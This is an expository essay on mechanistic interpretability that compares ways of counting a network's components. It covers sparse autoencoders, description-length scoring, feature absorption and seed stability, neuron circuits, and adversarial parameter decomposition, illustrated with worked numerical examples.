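Guda proposes that privileged geometry should, at a minimum, differ statistically from the rest of the residual stream. This condition is too easy to satisfy, because unless activations vary equally in every direction, some direction has the greatest variance and so differs statistically from the others. Bird's stricter condition is that the functions a network applies determine its privileged directions, whether or not activations gather around them. This covers MLP neurons but excludes any special axes that come only from the optimiser.

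It seems reasonable to require two things of a direction before counting it as a component. Changing the activations along it should affect the output differently from changing them along comparable directions, and it should pick out the same thing in every equivalent version of the network. The native axes of the residual stream fail the second requirement, because we can rotate the stream without changing what the network computes. The prediction direction meets the second requirement, at least for rotations, but Guda's experiments don't show that it meets the first. The lens vectors do better, because they rotate with the stream and the Anthropic researchers compared them with other meaningful directions, not just random ones.

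Even so, the lens vectors do not give a definite number of components. There is one for every token in the vocabulary, so, as with an SAE's dictionary, the same activation has many different descriptions. The researchers therefore allow only sums of a few vectors with no negative coefficients, and they describe their limit on the number of vectors as somewhat arbitrary. The set of lens vectors also depends on how the tokeniser splits text into tokens. In the basic method, a concept has its own lens vector only if its name is a single token.

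## Counting active units: neurons and learned dictionaries

The tokeniser fixes the number of lens vectors, but researchers choose the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. They don't have to make this choice for MLP neurons, because the architecture fixes their number. However, many researchers assumed that explanations using neurons would need far more parts.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

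Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because many neurons are polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The team suspected that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, which can work if only a few concepts occur at once. An SAE tries to recover these directions from the activations.

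For an activation vector h, the SAE first computes a coefficient for each of the N directions in its dictionary:

z = ReLU(W(h − b) + c)

It then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the directions d₁, …, d_N:

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_N d_N

Training adjusts the matrix W, the vectors b and c, and the directions, which all have length one. The aim is to lower the average, over many activations, of

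|h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_N)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, and λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. A direction and its coefficient make up an SAE feature, which is active on an input if its coefficient is above zero.

Suppose the dictionary has a single direction, b is zero, and h lies 3 units along that direction. The loss (3 − z)² + λz is lowest at z = 3 − λ/2, which is 2.9 for λ = 0.2. If h lay only 0.05 units along it, the best coefficient would be zero. The penalty therefore switches off features that would contribute little, but it also makes the remaining coefficients slightly too small. A newer design, the TopK SAE, avoids this shrinkage by dropping the penalty, keeping the k largest coefficients and setting the rest to zero. Researchers then choose the number of active features themselves, so that number is not evidence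 about the network.

Bricken's team trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 directions. One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature is active. The neuron that correlates best with it responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The team also trained a second transformer from another random seed, with its own SAE, and found a feature whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the Arabic feature. They picked this example partly because it is easy to check, but it shows that an SAE can find a recurring direction that no single neuron reveals.

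### Fewer active features from a longer dictionary

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A blue square activates two entries in a six-entry dictionary of individual colours and shapes, but only one in a nine-entry dictionary of colour-shape combinations.

The L1 penalty also favours the longer dictionary. Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length one and the activation is their sum. Both dictionaries can reconstruct it exactly, but the short one needs two coefficients of 1, for a total of 2, while the long one needs a single coefficient of √2 (about 1.41) along the diagonal between them. Training can therefore produce the dictionary of nine combinations even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

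As in the two-dimensional example, a dictionary that keeps growing can become a table of the data, with one entry per input. Minimizing the number of active features does not prevent this unless we also limit or penalize the dictionary's size.

### Charging for the dictionary

One way to charge for it is to ask how many bits it would take to send the activations to somebody else. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed scoring SAEs by this description length. If an input has L active features, each coefficient takes B bits and the dictionary has N entries, the sender needs at most about

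L(B + log₂ N)

bits, because each active feature requires a coefficient and a number that says which entry it is. Their example is an SAE for the language model GPT-2 with 65 active features per token and 25,000 entries. At 7 bits per coefficient, each token takes 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 activations directly would take 768 × 7 = 5,376 bits.

At the other extreme, we could give every possible text of 128 tokens its own entry. GPT-2 has 50,257 different tokens, so naming one of these texts takes 128 × log₂ 50,257, or about 1,999 bits, and the formula gives 2,006 bits in total. (The paper prints 13,993, which is 7 times 1,999 instead of 7 plus 1,999.) The ordinary SAE has a shorter description than either figure, but the comparison is unfair because the SAE captures only 93 per cent of the variance in the activations, while the alternatives are exact.

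These sums include the bits needed to name an entry but not those needed to write down the directions. Ayonrinde and colleagues include the directions in their definition of description length, but point out that this part has a fixed length, so it matters less as the data grow. For the SAE in the example, the directions take 25,000 × 768 × 7, or about 134 million bits, which is 1.3 bits per token over 100 million tokens. But the length is not fixed if the dictionary grows with the data. Suppose we give each of a million activation vectors its own entry. Naming an entry takes only 20 bits, so each vector seems to need 27. Writing out its direction takes another 5,376, so the whole scheme uses more bits than sending the activations directly.

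Ayonrinde and Pearce's group tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, comparing only SAEs with the same reconstruction error. The features of the SAE with the shortest description looked like pen strokes. Those of wider, sparser SAEs looked like whole digits from the data, and those of narrower SAEs looked like small fragments. This is encouraging, but the data set is simple and the researchers judged the features by eye. Bricken and colleagues had earlier tried an information score for language models and abandoned it because it did not generally track how interpretable or sparse the features were.

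The comparison also needs a tolerance for error. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small with the same sparsity penalty. The last column of the table shows the formula's results for five of them, at 7 bits per coefficient.

| Dictionary size | Active features per token | Squared error | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 584 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 788 |
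| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 904 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 958 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 1,035 |

With the penalty held fixed, the larger dictionaries mostly reduced the error rather than the number of active features. The smallest SAE has the shortest description, so it is the best choice if we accept an error of 2.8, but only the largest SAE achieves an error of 1.2.

### How the code affects the verdict

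Even with the tolerance fixed, we still have to choose a code. Suppose two concepts, A and B, are each present in 10 per cent of inputs. One dictionary has an entry for each. The other has three entries, for "A only", "B only" and "both". The second dictionary always needs fewer active features. To compare the description lengths, we can use the entropy

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is the average number of bits needed to report whether something with probability p happened.

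If A and B each occur in 10 per cent of inputs and are independent, they occur together in 1 per cent. Reporting A and B separately takes 2H(0.1) = 0.938 bits, while reporting A alone, B alone and both together as three features takes 2H(0.09) + H(0.01) = 0.954 bits. The two-entry dictionary gives the shorter description, although it averages 0.20 active features per input and the three-entry dictionary averages 0.19. If A and B occur together in 8 per cent of inputs, the three-entry dictionary gives the shorter description, at 0.685 bits. Adding a combined feature therefore shortens the description only when the combination is common enough.

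But this result depends on reporting each feature separately. A code that reported all the features together could exploit the correlation between A and B. It would take 0.680 bits with either dictionary, so it would give no reason to choose between them. Ayonrinde and colleagues require separate reports so that people can understand one feature without checking all the others. This is a sensible requirement for an explanation, but it comes from the reader's needs rather than from the network.

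### Splitting and absorption

When researchers enlarge a dictionary, one broad feature often splits into several narrower ones. Leask and colleagues cite a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, that splits into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one feature for words that start with a lower-case "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". They consider this splitting fairly harmless, because an analyst can find both features and add them together. But the number of features for a concept still depends on the size of the dictionary. Bushnaq and colleagues report less splitting when they decompose the weights instead.

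Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a network has one direction for "starts with S" and another for the word "short", and the word activates both. An SAE can use one fewer active feature on this word by pointing the "short" feature along the sum of the two directions and switching off the "starts with S" feature. The reconstruction is still exact and the dictionary is no larger, but the "starts with S" feature now has an exception that its other examples don't suggest.

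Chanin and colleagues first reproduced this with artificial data containing four concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, an SAE with four entries recovered all of them. When a specific concept occurred only alongside a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general concept into the specific one. The general concept was present in 25 per cent of inputs and the specific one in 5 per cent, so we can calculate how different measures score the two solutions.

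| Solution | Active features per input | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|
| General and specific features, reported separately | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| Absorption, reported separately | 0.25 | 1.01 |
| General feature first, specific one only if the general one is active | 0.30 | 0.99 |

The bit counts here cover only which features are active. With separate reports, absorption does better on both measures. The last row uses a hierarchical code of the kind Ayonrinde and colleagues suggested for categories such as animals and birds. This code uses no bits to record whether a word is "short" when the word doesn't start with S, which makes the solution without absorption the shortest. The first and third rows have the same features, so the choice of code alone determines whether their description is shorter than the one with absorption.

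The same thing happens in language models. In one SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that responds to most words starting with S but not to "short". A feature specific to "short" is active instead. Its direction is only about a fifth as aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the main feature's is, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Ablating it made the model much less likely to name S as the first letter. Ablating it had no significant effect once the researchers had removed the "starts with S" part of its direction, so the model had been using the first-letter information that the SAE had put in the "short" feature.

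They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released, and more of it in wider or sparser SAEs. They think their measure underestimates the problem because it counts only cases in which the main features are completely inactive and one other feature clearly takes over. An analyst who picks the SAE with the fewest active features may therefore get features with more hidden exceptions.

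### Is there a right size for the dictionary?

Some researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would find a canonical set of features. Leask and colleagues require such a set to be unique, complete and atomic (none of its features splits into smaller parts). They tested completeness by moving features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. They classed a feature as novel if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every feature direction in the smaller SAE (the cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones).

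Adding the larger SAE's novel features to the smaller SAE generally lowered its error, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. For example, the SAE with 1,536 entries had a feature for the phrase "make sure", and the one with 768 had nothing similar. On tokens where this feature was active, the smaller SAE's squared error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 elsewhere. The difference was smaller for the larger SAE, with 2.52 on those tokens and 2.23 elsewhere. The larger SAE's remaining features overlapped with ones the smaller SAE already had. Replacing the smaller SAE's versions with these lowered both the error and the number of active features on average.

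To test whether features are atomic, the team trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions in another SAE's dictionary. The meta-SAE has 2,304 entries and uses about four of them for each direction. It splits a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The team also gave a language model descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick that feature out of five. The language model picked correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

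The case against completeness is stronger than the case against atomicity. The meta-SAE explains only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions it decomposes. Its size was also a choice, so its own entries may be no more atomic than the features they divide. Still, the experiments show that the features of a large SAE often have recognisable parts, and that making the dictionary larger does not lead to a list of indivisible features. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and using whichever suits the task.

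### The same data with another random seed

If a set of features is unique, two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights should find the same set. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 entries on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired the features one to one to maximize the average similarity, once using the dictionary directions and once using the rows of W. They called a feature shared if it had the same partner both times and a cosine of at least 0.7 with that partner.

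Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. For an SAE with about 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Many of these unshared features had poor explanations, but some had good ones, such as a feature that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A single training run can therefore miss interpretable features.

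Larger dictionaries and more active features reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, which may explain why earlier studies of small L1 SAEs found that over 90 per cent of features were shared. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up activation space but does not list the features the model "truly" uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues replied in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (June 2026). They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature in one run had a close match in the others, again with a threshold of 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. The table shows how the shares of stable features (reappearing in at least 95 per cent of runs) and unstable features (at most 5 per cent) vary with the design.

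| Type of SAE | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

Removing the stable features also did much more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing the unstable ones. Unstable features are active less often, so Gerasimov and colleagues compensated by removing four of them for every stable one. When the team trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable features nearly disappeared, although automatic methods still produced high-scoring explanations for many features. Stability is therefore better evidence than a plausible explanation that a feature reflects something the network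 learned in training.

They suggest that many unstable features result from the freedom to choose axes. In an artificial data set, they placed 80 directions throughout a 32-dimensional space and another 20 in a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time. Each feature the SAEs found in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because different SAEs divided the plane differently. This is the same ambiguity as in the two-dimensional example, where several sets of axes could describe one set of points.

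In GPT-2, the unstable features of one SAE also span much the same region as those of another, but that region has an effective dimension of about 60 per cent of the whole space, compared with 80 per cent for the stable features. Two regions that large would overlap considerably even if they were unrelated, so the GPT-2 result is less striking than the result for the artificial plane. Gerasimov's team acknowledges that the choice of axes may not explain every unstable feature.

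Other work also distinguishes what an SAE does from which features it contains. In networks that solve equations from physics, *PhysSAE* (2026) found an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35 between matched features from different SAE seeds, but its measure of where causal effects are located was stable across separately trained networks. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that similar functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

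*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) studies one remedy, regularising the SAE's weights. Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the features of several SAEs, removed duplicates, and built a dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. But a stable feature can still be misleading. Absorption lowers the training loss whenever one concept implies another, so features from SAEs trained with different seeds may well have the same exceptions.

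### Neurons and SAE features on the same task

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features by counting how many of each they needed for the same behaviour, subject-verb agreement. Given "The secretaries near the cars", for example, Llama 3.1 8B should assign a higher probability to "have" than to "has" as the next word. Each sentence has a partner whose subject differs in number. The researchers used four types of sentence, with 300 pairs of each type to find a circuit and 40 more to test it.

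They measured the behaviour as the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the other form. Suppose this difference is 4 in the intact model and 0 when every unit is set to its average activation. If the difference is 3.8 when only the circuit works normally, the circuit's faithfulness is 3.8/4 = 0.95. If the difference is 0.2 when only the circuit is ablated, its completeness is 0.2/4 = 0.05 (lower is better). Both tests are necessary because the rest of the network might be able to produce the behaviour even when the circuit can produce it alone.

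Nobody can test every possible circuit, so the researchers gave each unit a score for its estimated importance and kept the units with the highest scores. They began with Integrated Gradients, which scores a unit as

(v − v′) × average slope of the behaviour with respect to v

where v is the unit's activation on the sentence and v′ its activation on the partner sentence. The method averages the slope over ten steps between the two values. These scores produced the neuron circuits that were a hundred times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features.

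They then switched to RelP, which ranks the units using a simplified copy of the model. Many of the nonlinear steps in Llama multiply a signal by a factor that depends on the input. RelP holds these factors fixed at their values for the current sentence, so a single slope is enough. The two halves of a gated MLP still multiply each other, so increasing both by 1 per cent increases their product by about 2 per cent. RelP halves the slope there to avoid counting the effect twice. The researchers tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

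With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the gap between neurons and SAE features closed. RelP also improved circuits of MLP outputs and slightly improved circuits of features from SAEs trained on those outputs, but it did not help SAEs trained on the residual stream. The neurons remained a sparse basis when the researchers ranked units without the partner sentences and when they set ablated units to zero instead of to their averages. The results were similar in Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters.

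### Why the count changed

Moving from MLP outputs to neurons affected the count by changing the list of possible parts, while switching attribution methods affected it by improving the search over the same list. The larger neuron circuits found with Integrated Gradients were therefore not the smallest available. Two hundred is also an upper limit on the size of the smallest circuit, since a better method might find a smaller one.

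The number also depends on what counts as the same unit. Arora and colleagues treat a neuron at two different tokens as two units. In one of their circuits for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", a neuron in layer 19 that responds to plural subjects appears at the subject, at the preposition and at the noun before the verb, so it counts three times. The SAE circuits could include the SAE's leftover error as a unit, so a whole vector of unexplained activity could count as one unit.

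Arora's team attributes the gap between neurons and MLP outputs to the neurons' privileged axes. This is plausible because the outputs use the axes of the residual stream, which the architecture does not single out. The matrix W₂ also spreads each neuron's effect over nearly all of the 4,096 output coordinates in its layer, so a circuit that needs only one neuron from a layer may need thousands of output coordinates instead.

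Each neuron takes slightly more bits to name than an output coordinate, because there are more neurons to choose from. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, so naming one takes about 19 bits, compared with 17 for an output coordinate. This small disadvantage hardly matters when the neuron circuit is a hundred times smaller.

Privileged axes do not guarantee small circuits, because a network could still spread each computation over most of its neurons. Arora and colleagues suggest that newer architectures favour sparse activity, for example through gated MLPs. A circuit can also be small without privileged axes. The model applies no nonlinear function along the directions of an SAE, yet SAE circuits are about as small as neuron circuits, because the SAE's training selected those directions for sparsity. A low count therefore does not show that the model itself treats the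 parts separately.

A direct test of the explanation would be to rotate the neuron activations at random and trace circuits among the rotated units. The rotation would preserve the number of units and the information they carry, but the units would no longer line up with the nonlinear function. If the resulting circuits were about as large as those for MLP outputs, the alignment would be the likely reason that neuron circuits are smaller.

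Neurons and SAE features do about equally well on the count, so we have to choose between them for other reasons. Neurons reproduce the MLP exactly, need no extra training, and don't depend on a dictionary size or an SAE's random seed. The tie is also more impressive for neurons, because SAE training explicitly rewards sparse activity and Llama's training did not. But a neuron can be hard to describe. One important neuron in the agreement circuit is positive for the English word "it" and negative for various Russian nouns and pronouns. Subject–verb agreement is also a narrow task, and the tie might not hold for behaviours that draw on more concepts.

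Arora and colleagues also traced how a chat-tuned Llama model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They excluded 12 neurons by hand from all such circuits, and for this question their method returned 257 neurons. They then picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron could make the model give the state instead of its capital. Reducing the 257 neurons to a six-part explanation that people can follow required a judgement about meaning.

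## Counting components in the weights

Parameter decomposition divides up a network's weights, whereas neurons and SAE features divide up its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) introduced the approach with the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact may belong to many neurons in several layers, but Braun and colleagues suppose that it is a single vector in weight space. Removing that vector should change the output only when the network uses the fact.

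Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into components P₁, …, P_C that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any one input and each as simple as possible. These two goals conflict. If the whole network is one component, each input needs only one, but that component is as complex as the network. If every weight is its own component, the components are simple, but each input needs a huge number of them.

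### From bits to a loss

Braun and colleagues use description length to trade the number of components against their simplicity. Suppose first that every component is a rank-one matrix, which reads one direction in its input and writes along one direction in its output. For each input, we want to report how much each component contributed to the output, using α bits per contribution. Reporting all of them takes Cα bits. If most are zero, it is shorter to list only the others, at

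α + log₂ C

bits each, as in the code that Ayonrinde and colleagues used for SAE features. With 1,024 components and α = 8, the full list takes 8,192 bits, while a list of ten active components takes 180.

Now suppose that two rank-one components are usually active together. Reporting them separately takes 2α + 2log₂ C bits. If we merge them into one component of rank two, a single number identifies both, and the cost falls to 2α + log₂ C. But we then have to report both values even when the network uses only one of them. For components of any rank, the description length for an input x is

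L(x) = Σ [α · rank(P_c) + log₂ C]

where the sum runs over the active components, and a component's rank is the total over all its weight matrices. The full loss adds a penalty for any difference between the sum of the components and the original weights.

We can work out when merging pays. Suppose two rank-one components are each active on s inputs, and a fraction q of the inputs that activate one also activate the other. Kept apart, they cost 2s(α + log₂ C) bits. The merged component is active on (2 − q)s inputs and costs (2 − q)s(2α + log₂ C). If C is large enough that one merger hardly changes log₂ C, merging is cheaper when

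α < q/(1 − q) × (log₂ C)/2

Bushnaq and colleagues give the same rule for the clustering step of their later method. For 1,024 components, it leads to these thresholds:

| α | Merge two components if they overlap on more than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% of inputs |
| 5 | 50% |
| 20 | 80% |
| 100 | 95% |

At α = 0, there is no penalty on rank, so all the components merge into one, which is just the original network. As α grows without limit, every component ends up with rank one, apart from those that are always active together. Changing α can therefore take the number of components from one to thousands, even though the network stays the same.

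α was originally the precision of a reported contribution, but Braun and colleagues treat it as a setting for the resolution of the decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues justify it by what readers need. A high value keeps the explanation of a single input short, while a low value makes it easier to recognise the same component across many inputs. They did not tune α carefully, and mostly studied the rank-one pieces without merging them.

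### Testing whether the network needs a component

Braun and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the network's output, then trained the k largest contributors to reproduce that output. This worked on toy networks but made the result depend on k. One toy network computed 100 functions, and each input used one of them on average. More components computed two functions when k averaged 1, while some functions were spread over several components when it averaged 1.28.

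*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* replaced both k and the gradient estimates with a direct test. The method splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents. An auxiliary network predicts a causal importance g, between 0 and 1, for each subcomponent on each input. During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g = 1, the subcomponent stays intact. If g = 0.6, it loses up to 40 per cent of its size, and if g = 0, it can lose any amount. The network has to give its original output with these altered weights. It could do so trivially if every g were 1, so a penalty pushes the importances down, and only subcomponents whose removal would damage the output should keep a high one. The number of active subcomponents is now a result of training, though it still depends on how heavily the penalty weighs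 against errors in the output.

### The lookup table

The random numbers matter because the lookup table that Bushnaq and colleagues describe, with one component per training example, would pass a weaker test. A small example of our own shows the problem. A network with weights (2, 1) computes 2x₁ + x₂. Its two training inputs are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the correct outputs are 3 and 1.

For the first input, we can make up the component P_A = (3, 0), which gives 3, and for the second, P_B = (0, −1), which gives 1. A leftover component P_L = (−1, 2), which we never count as important, makes the components add up to the weights, (2, 1). Each input needs only one component and the fit is exact, but we chose P_A and P_B without looking at the network's weights.

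On the first input, P_B and P_L count as unimportant, so we should be able to remove either or both:

| Components left in place | Total weights | Output for (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| P_A | (3, 0) | 3 |
| P_A and P_B | (3, −1) | 2 |
| P_A and P_L | (2, 2) | 4 |
| all three | (2, 1) | 3 |

P_B lowers the output by 1 and P_L raises it by 1, so they cancel. The output is therefore right if we remove both or neither, but wrong if we remove only one. A test that always removes all the unimportant components together would miss this, but a test that removes them by random amounts catches it.

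To pass the stricter test, each unimportant component must contribute nothing by itself. P_B must give zero on (1, 1), P_A must give zero on (1, −1), and P_L must give zero on both. The only solution is

P_A = (1.5, 1.5), P_B = (0.5, −0.5), P_L = (0, 0)

and these components do depend on the network, since each is the part of (2, 1) that lies along one of the inputs. A third training example can't have a component of its own, because that component would have to give zero on the first two inputs, and only the zero vector does. The table therefore cannot grow with the data. Larger networks can have more components than dimensions, but there too, a made-up component has to leave the output alone on every input that doesn't need it.

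The stricter test also lets us combine explanations. If we add the two components from the lookup table, we get (3, −1), which gives 2 and 4 on the two inputs instead of 3 and 1. The components that pass the test add up to (2, 1), which gives the right output on both. Bushnaq and colleagues want this property so that explanations of single inputs can eventually be combined into an explanation of the whole network.

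However, the test does not force us to split anything. The undivided network (2, 1) passes too, and over the two inputs it is active twice, which is also the total for the two separate components. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore add a second penalty, in which a component that is important s times costs

s log₂(1 + s)

The undivided network has a penalty of 2 log₂ 3 = 3.17 and the two components have a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, so the split is better. But suppose we add the input (1, 0), which needs both components. The undivided network is now active three times and its penalty is 3 log₂ 4 = 6, while the two components are active four times in total and their penalty is 2 × 2 log₂ 3 = 6.34. The undivided network now has fewer activations and a lower penalty. As with the four points and the rotated axes, the best choice depends on which inputs we include.

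### Decomposing a language model

In a large network, the harmful combinations may be too rare for random sampling to find. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added an adversary, a second optimiser that searches for the removals that damage the output most. They used this method, called adversarial parameter decomposition, on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the embedding.

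The decomposition splits the model's 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were still in use at the end of training. An average token needed 205, or about nine per matrix. Each subcomponent consists of two vectors with a total of 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix, so the 205 contain between 0.3 and 0.8 million numbers, at most 3 per cent of the model's 28 million weights. All 9,972 contain between 15 and 38 million. The decomposition therefore greatly shortens the description of what the network does on a single token, but may not shorten the description of the whole network.

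The original model's prediction loss was 2.71. The sum of all the subcomponents had a loss of 2.72, which rose to 2.94 when only those with an importance above zero for the current token were used. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12 per cent of its training, so the subcomponents marked as unimportant still account for some of its ability.

Bushnaq and colleagues also gave the adversary more time to search than it had during training. They measured the damage as the KL divergence between the original and altered models' predictions, which is zero if the predictions are identical.

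| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gave each of the 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most ln 50,277, or about 10.8. After 160 steps, the adversary could remove only parts that the method had marked as unimportant and still make the model worse than one that had learned nothing. Some of those parts therefore matter, at least in combination. The adversary had to use the same settings for all 128 text sequences in the test, so it was not exploiting the quirks of a single text.

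Even so, a good decomposition doesn't have to survive every possible attack. Suppose a network contains 1,000 circuits that it isn't using on the current input, and each shifts an output by 0.01 up or down at random. Together they typically shift it by about 0.3. An adversary that removes only those pushing the output down leaves about 500 pushing it up, for a total shift of 5. Most people would still say the network wasn't using these circuits. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring a decomposition to be robust only to the removals researchers are likely to make in practice, though they think their own could be much more robust. If we follow this suggestion, the number of important components depends partly on what we plan to do with them.

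### Counting against transcoders

A transcoder is like an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing one set of activations. Each feature in a per-layer transcoder writes to one layer, while a feature in a cross-layer transcoder can write to several. The adversarial method needs subcomponents from two matrices to reproduce one MLP. One active part therefore represents a different amount of machinery in each method.

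Bushnaq and colleagues dealt with this by counting in three ways: active parts per module, active parts per reconstructed MLP, and total parameters in the active parts. They replaced all four MLPs at once and measured how much the prediction loss rose. For a given level of sparsity, the loss rose less with their method, whichever count they used. This is more convincing than a comparison using one count, because the result doesn't depend on a single definition of a part.

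The choice of training objective mattered more. Transcoders are normally trained to match each layer's activations, while the adversarial method trains subcomponents to match the final output. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, some raised the loss by only about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for the subcomponents. But those transcoders had learned to work with the original model's activations. When they received activations containing errors from earlier replacements, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5. The subcomponents raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 across all conditions. A sparse replacement can therefore score well on one test without computing what the MLP computes.

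The researchers also tested whether extra capacity leads to splitting, as it does in SAEs. They ran their method with between about 19,000 and 156,000 available subcomponents, and each time it used between 6,500 and 7,000. (The figure of 9,972 for the main decomposition is based on a different threshold for counting a subcomponent as in use.) The number of transcoder features in use, by contrast, grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary. In one comparison, 57 per cent of the features of a small transcoder had more than one close match in a larger one, against 2.7 per cent for the smallest and largest weight decompositions.

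The steady count is good evidence against splitting, at least in this model. The 2.7 per cent is weaker evidence, because subcomponents from different runs were generally not very similar, and a subcomponent with no close match can't have two close matches. An apparent case of splitting in the 2025 paper resulted from a mathematical error that allowed negative importances, according to *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the announcement of the newer method.

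### Whether this presupposes less

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that parameter decomposition makes fewer assumptions than transcoders do about the form of a network's computation. A transcoder is a different kind of network from the MLP it replaces, and researchers must choose its size. By contrast, every combination of parameter components is a possible setting of the original network's weights.

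The method's count of rank-one pieces and the result of every ablation test also stay the same under a function-preserving change of coordinates, whereas a count of active coordinates can change. Suppose the change turns a weight matrix W into BWA⁻¹, where A and B are invertible. A rank-one piece uvᵀ becomes (Bu)(vᵀA⁻¹), which still has rank one. The new pieces add up to the new matrix, and removing any of them has the same effect on the output as before.

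The earlier method is less secure. Rank has no usable gradient, so Braun and colleagues penalised a Schatten norm instead, which adds up the singular values of a matrix after raising each to a power p below 1. The result survives rotations but not other invertible changes. Suppose the value matrix of an attention head is diagonal with entries 3 and 1, and the part of the output matrix that reads from it is diagonal with entries 1 and 1. With p = 1/2, the penalty is

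√3 + √1 + √1 + √1 = 4.73

If we stretch the head's first value coordinate tenfold and correct for this in the output matrix, the value matrix's entries become 30 and 1, and the output matrix's become 0.1 and 1. The penalty rises to 7.79, although the total rank is still 4 and the head computes the same function. Using rank-one subcomponents from the start avoids this problem. In practice the coordinates might still affect the outcome, because the newer method trains its subcomponents with a version of Adam and penalises squared errors in individual weights.

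Writing the weights as a sum is an assumption too. Consider again the toy network b·ReLU(ax), now with a = 2 and b = 3, which computes 6x for positive x. If each weight is one component, the network needs both. But for positive weights we could use the coordinates

p = ab and q = ln(a/b)

in which the same network is (6, −0.41). The output depends only on p, so we can remove the component (0, −0.41), wholly or partly, without changing anything. The network now needs one component instead of two.

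Within a single matrix, there is a good reason to prefer the ordinary coordinates, however many components they give. Adding two components adds their effects on the matrix's output, since (P₁ + P₂)h = P₁h + P₂h. This reason doesn't extend across layers, where the effects of the weights multiply. Braun and colleagues tested their premise, which they call the assumption of parameter linearity, by removing random combinations of inactive components from a toy network. They regard it as an open empirical question for larger networks. They also acknowledge that rank depends on how the network is divided into layers. A network that spreads a computation over two layers may get a higher rank than one that does essentially the same computation in a single layer.

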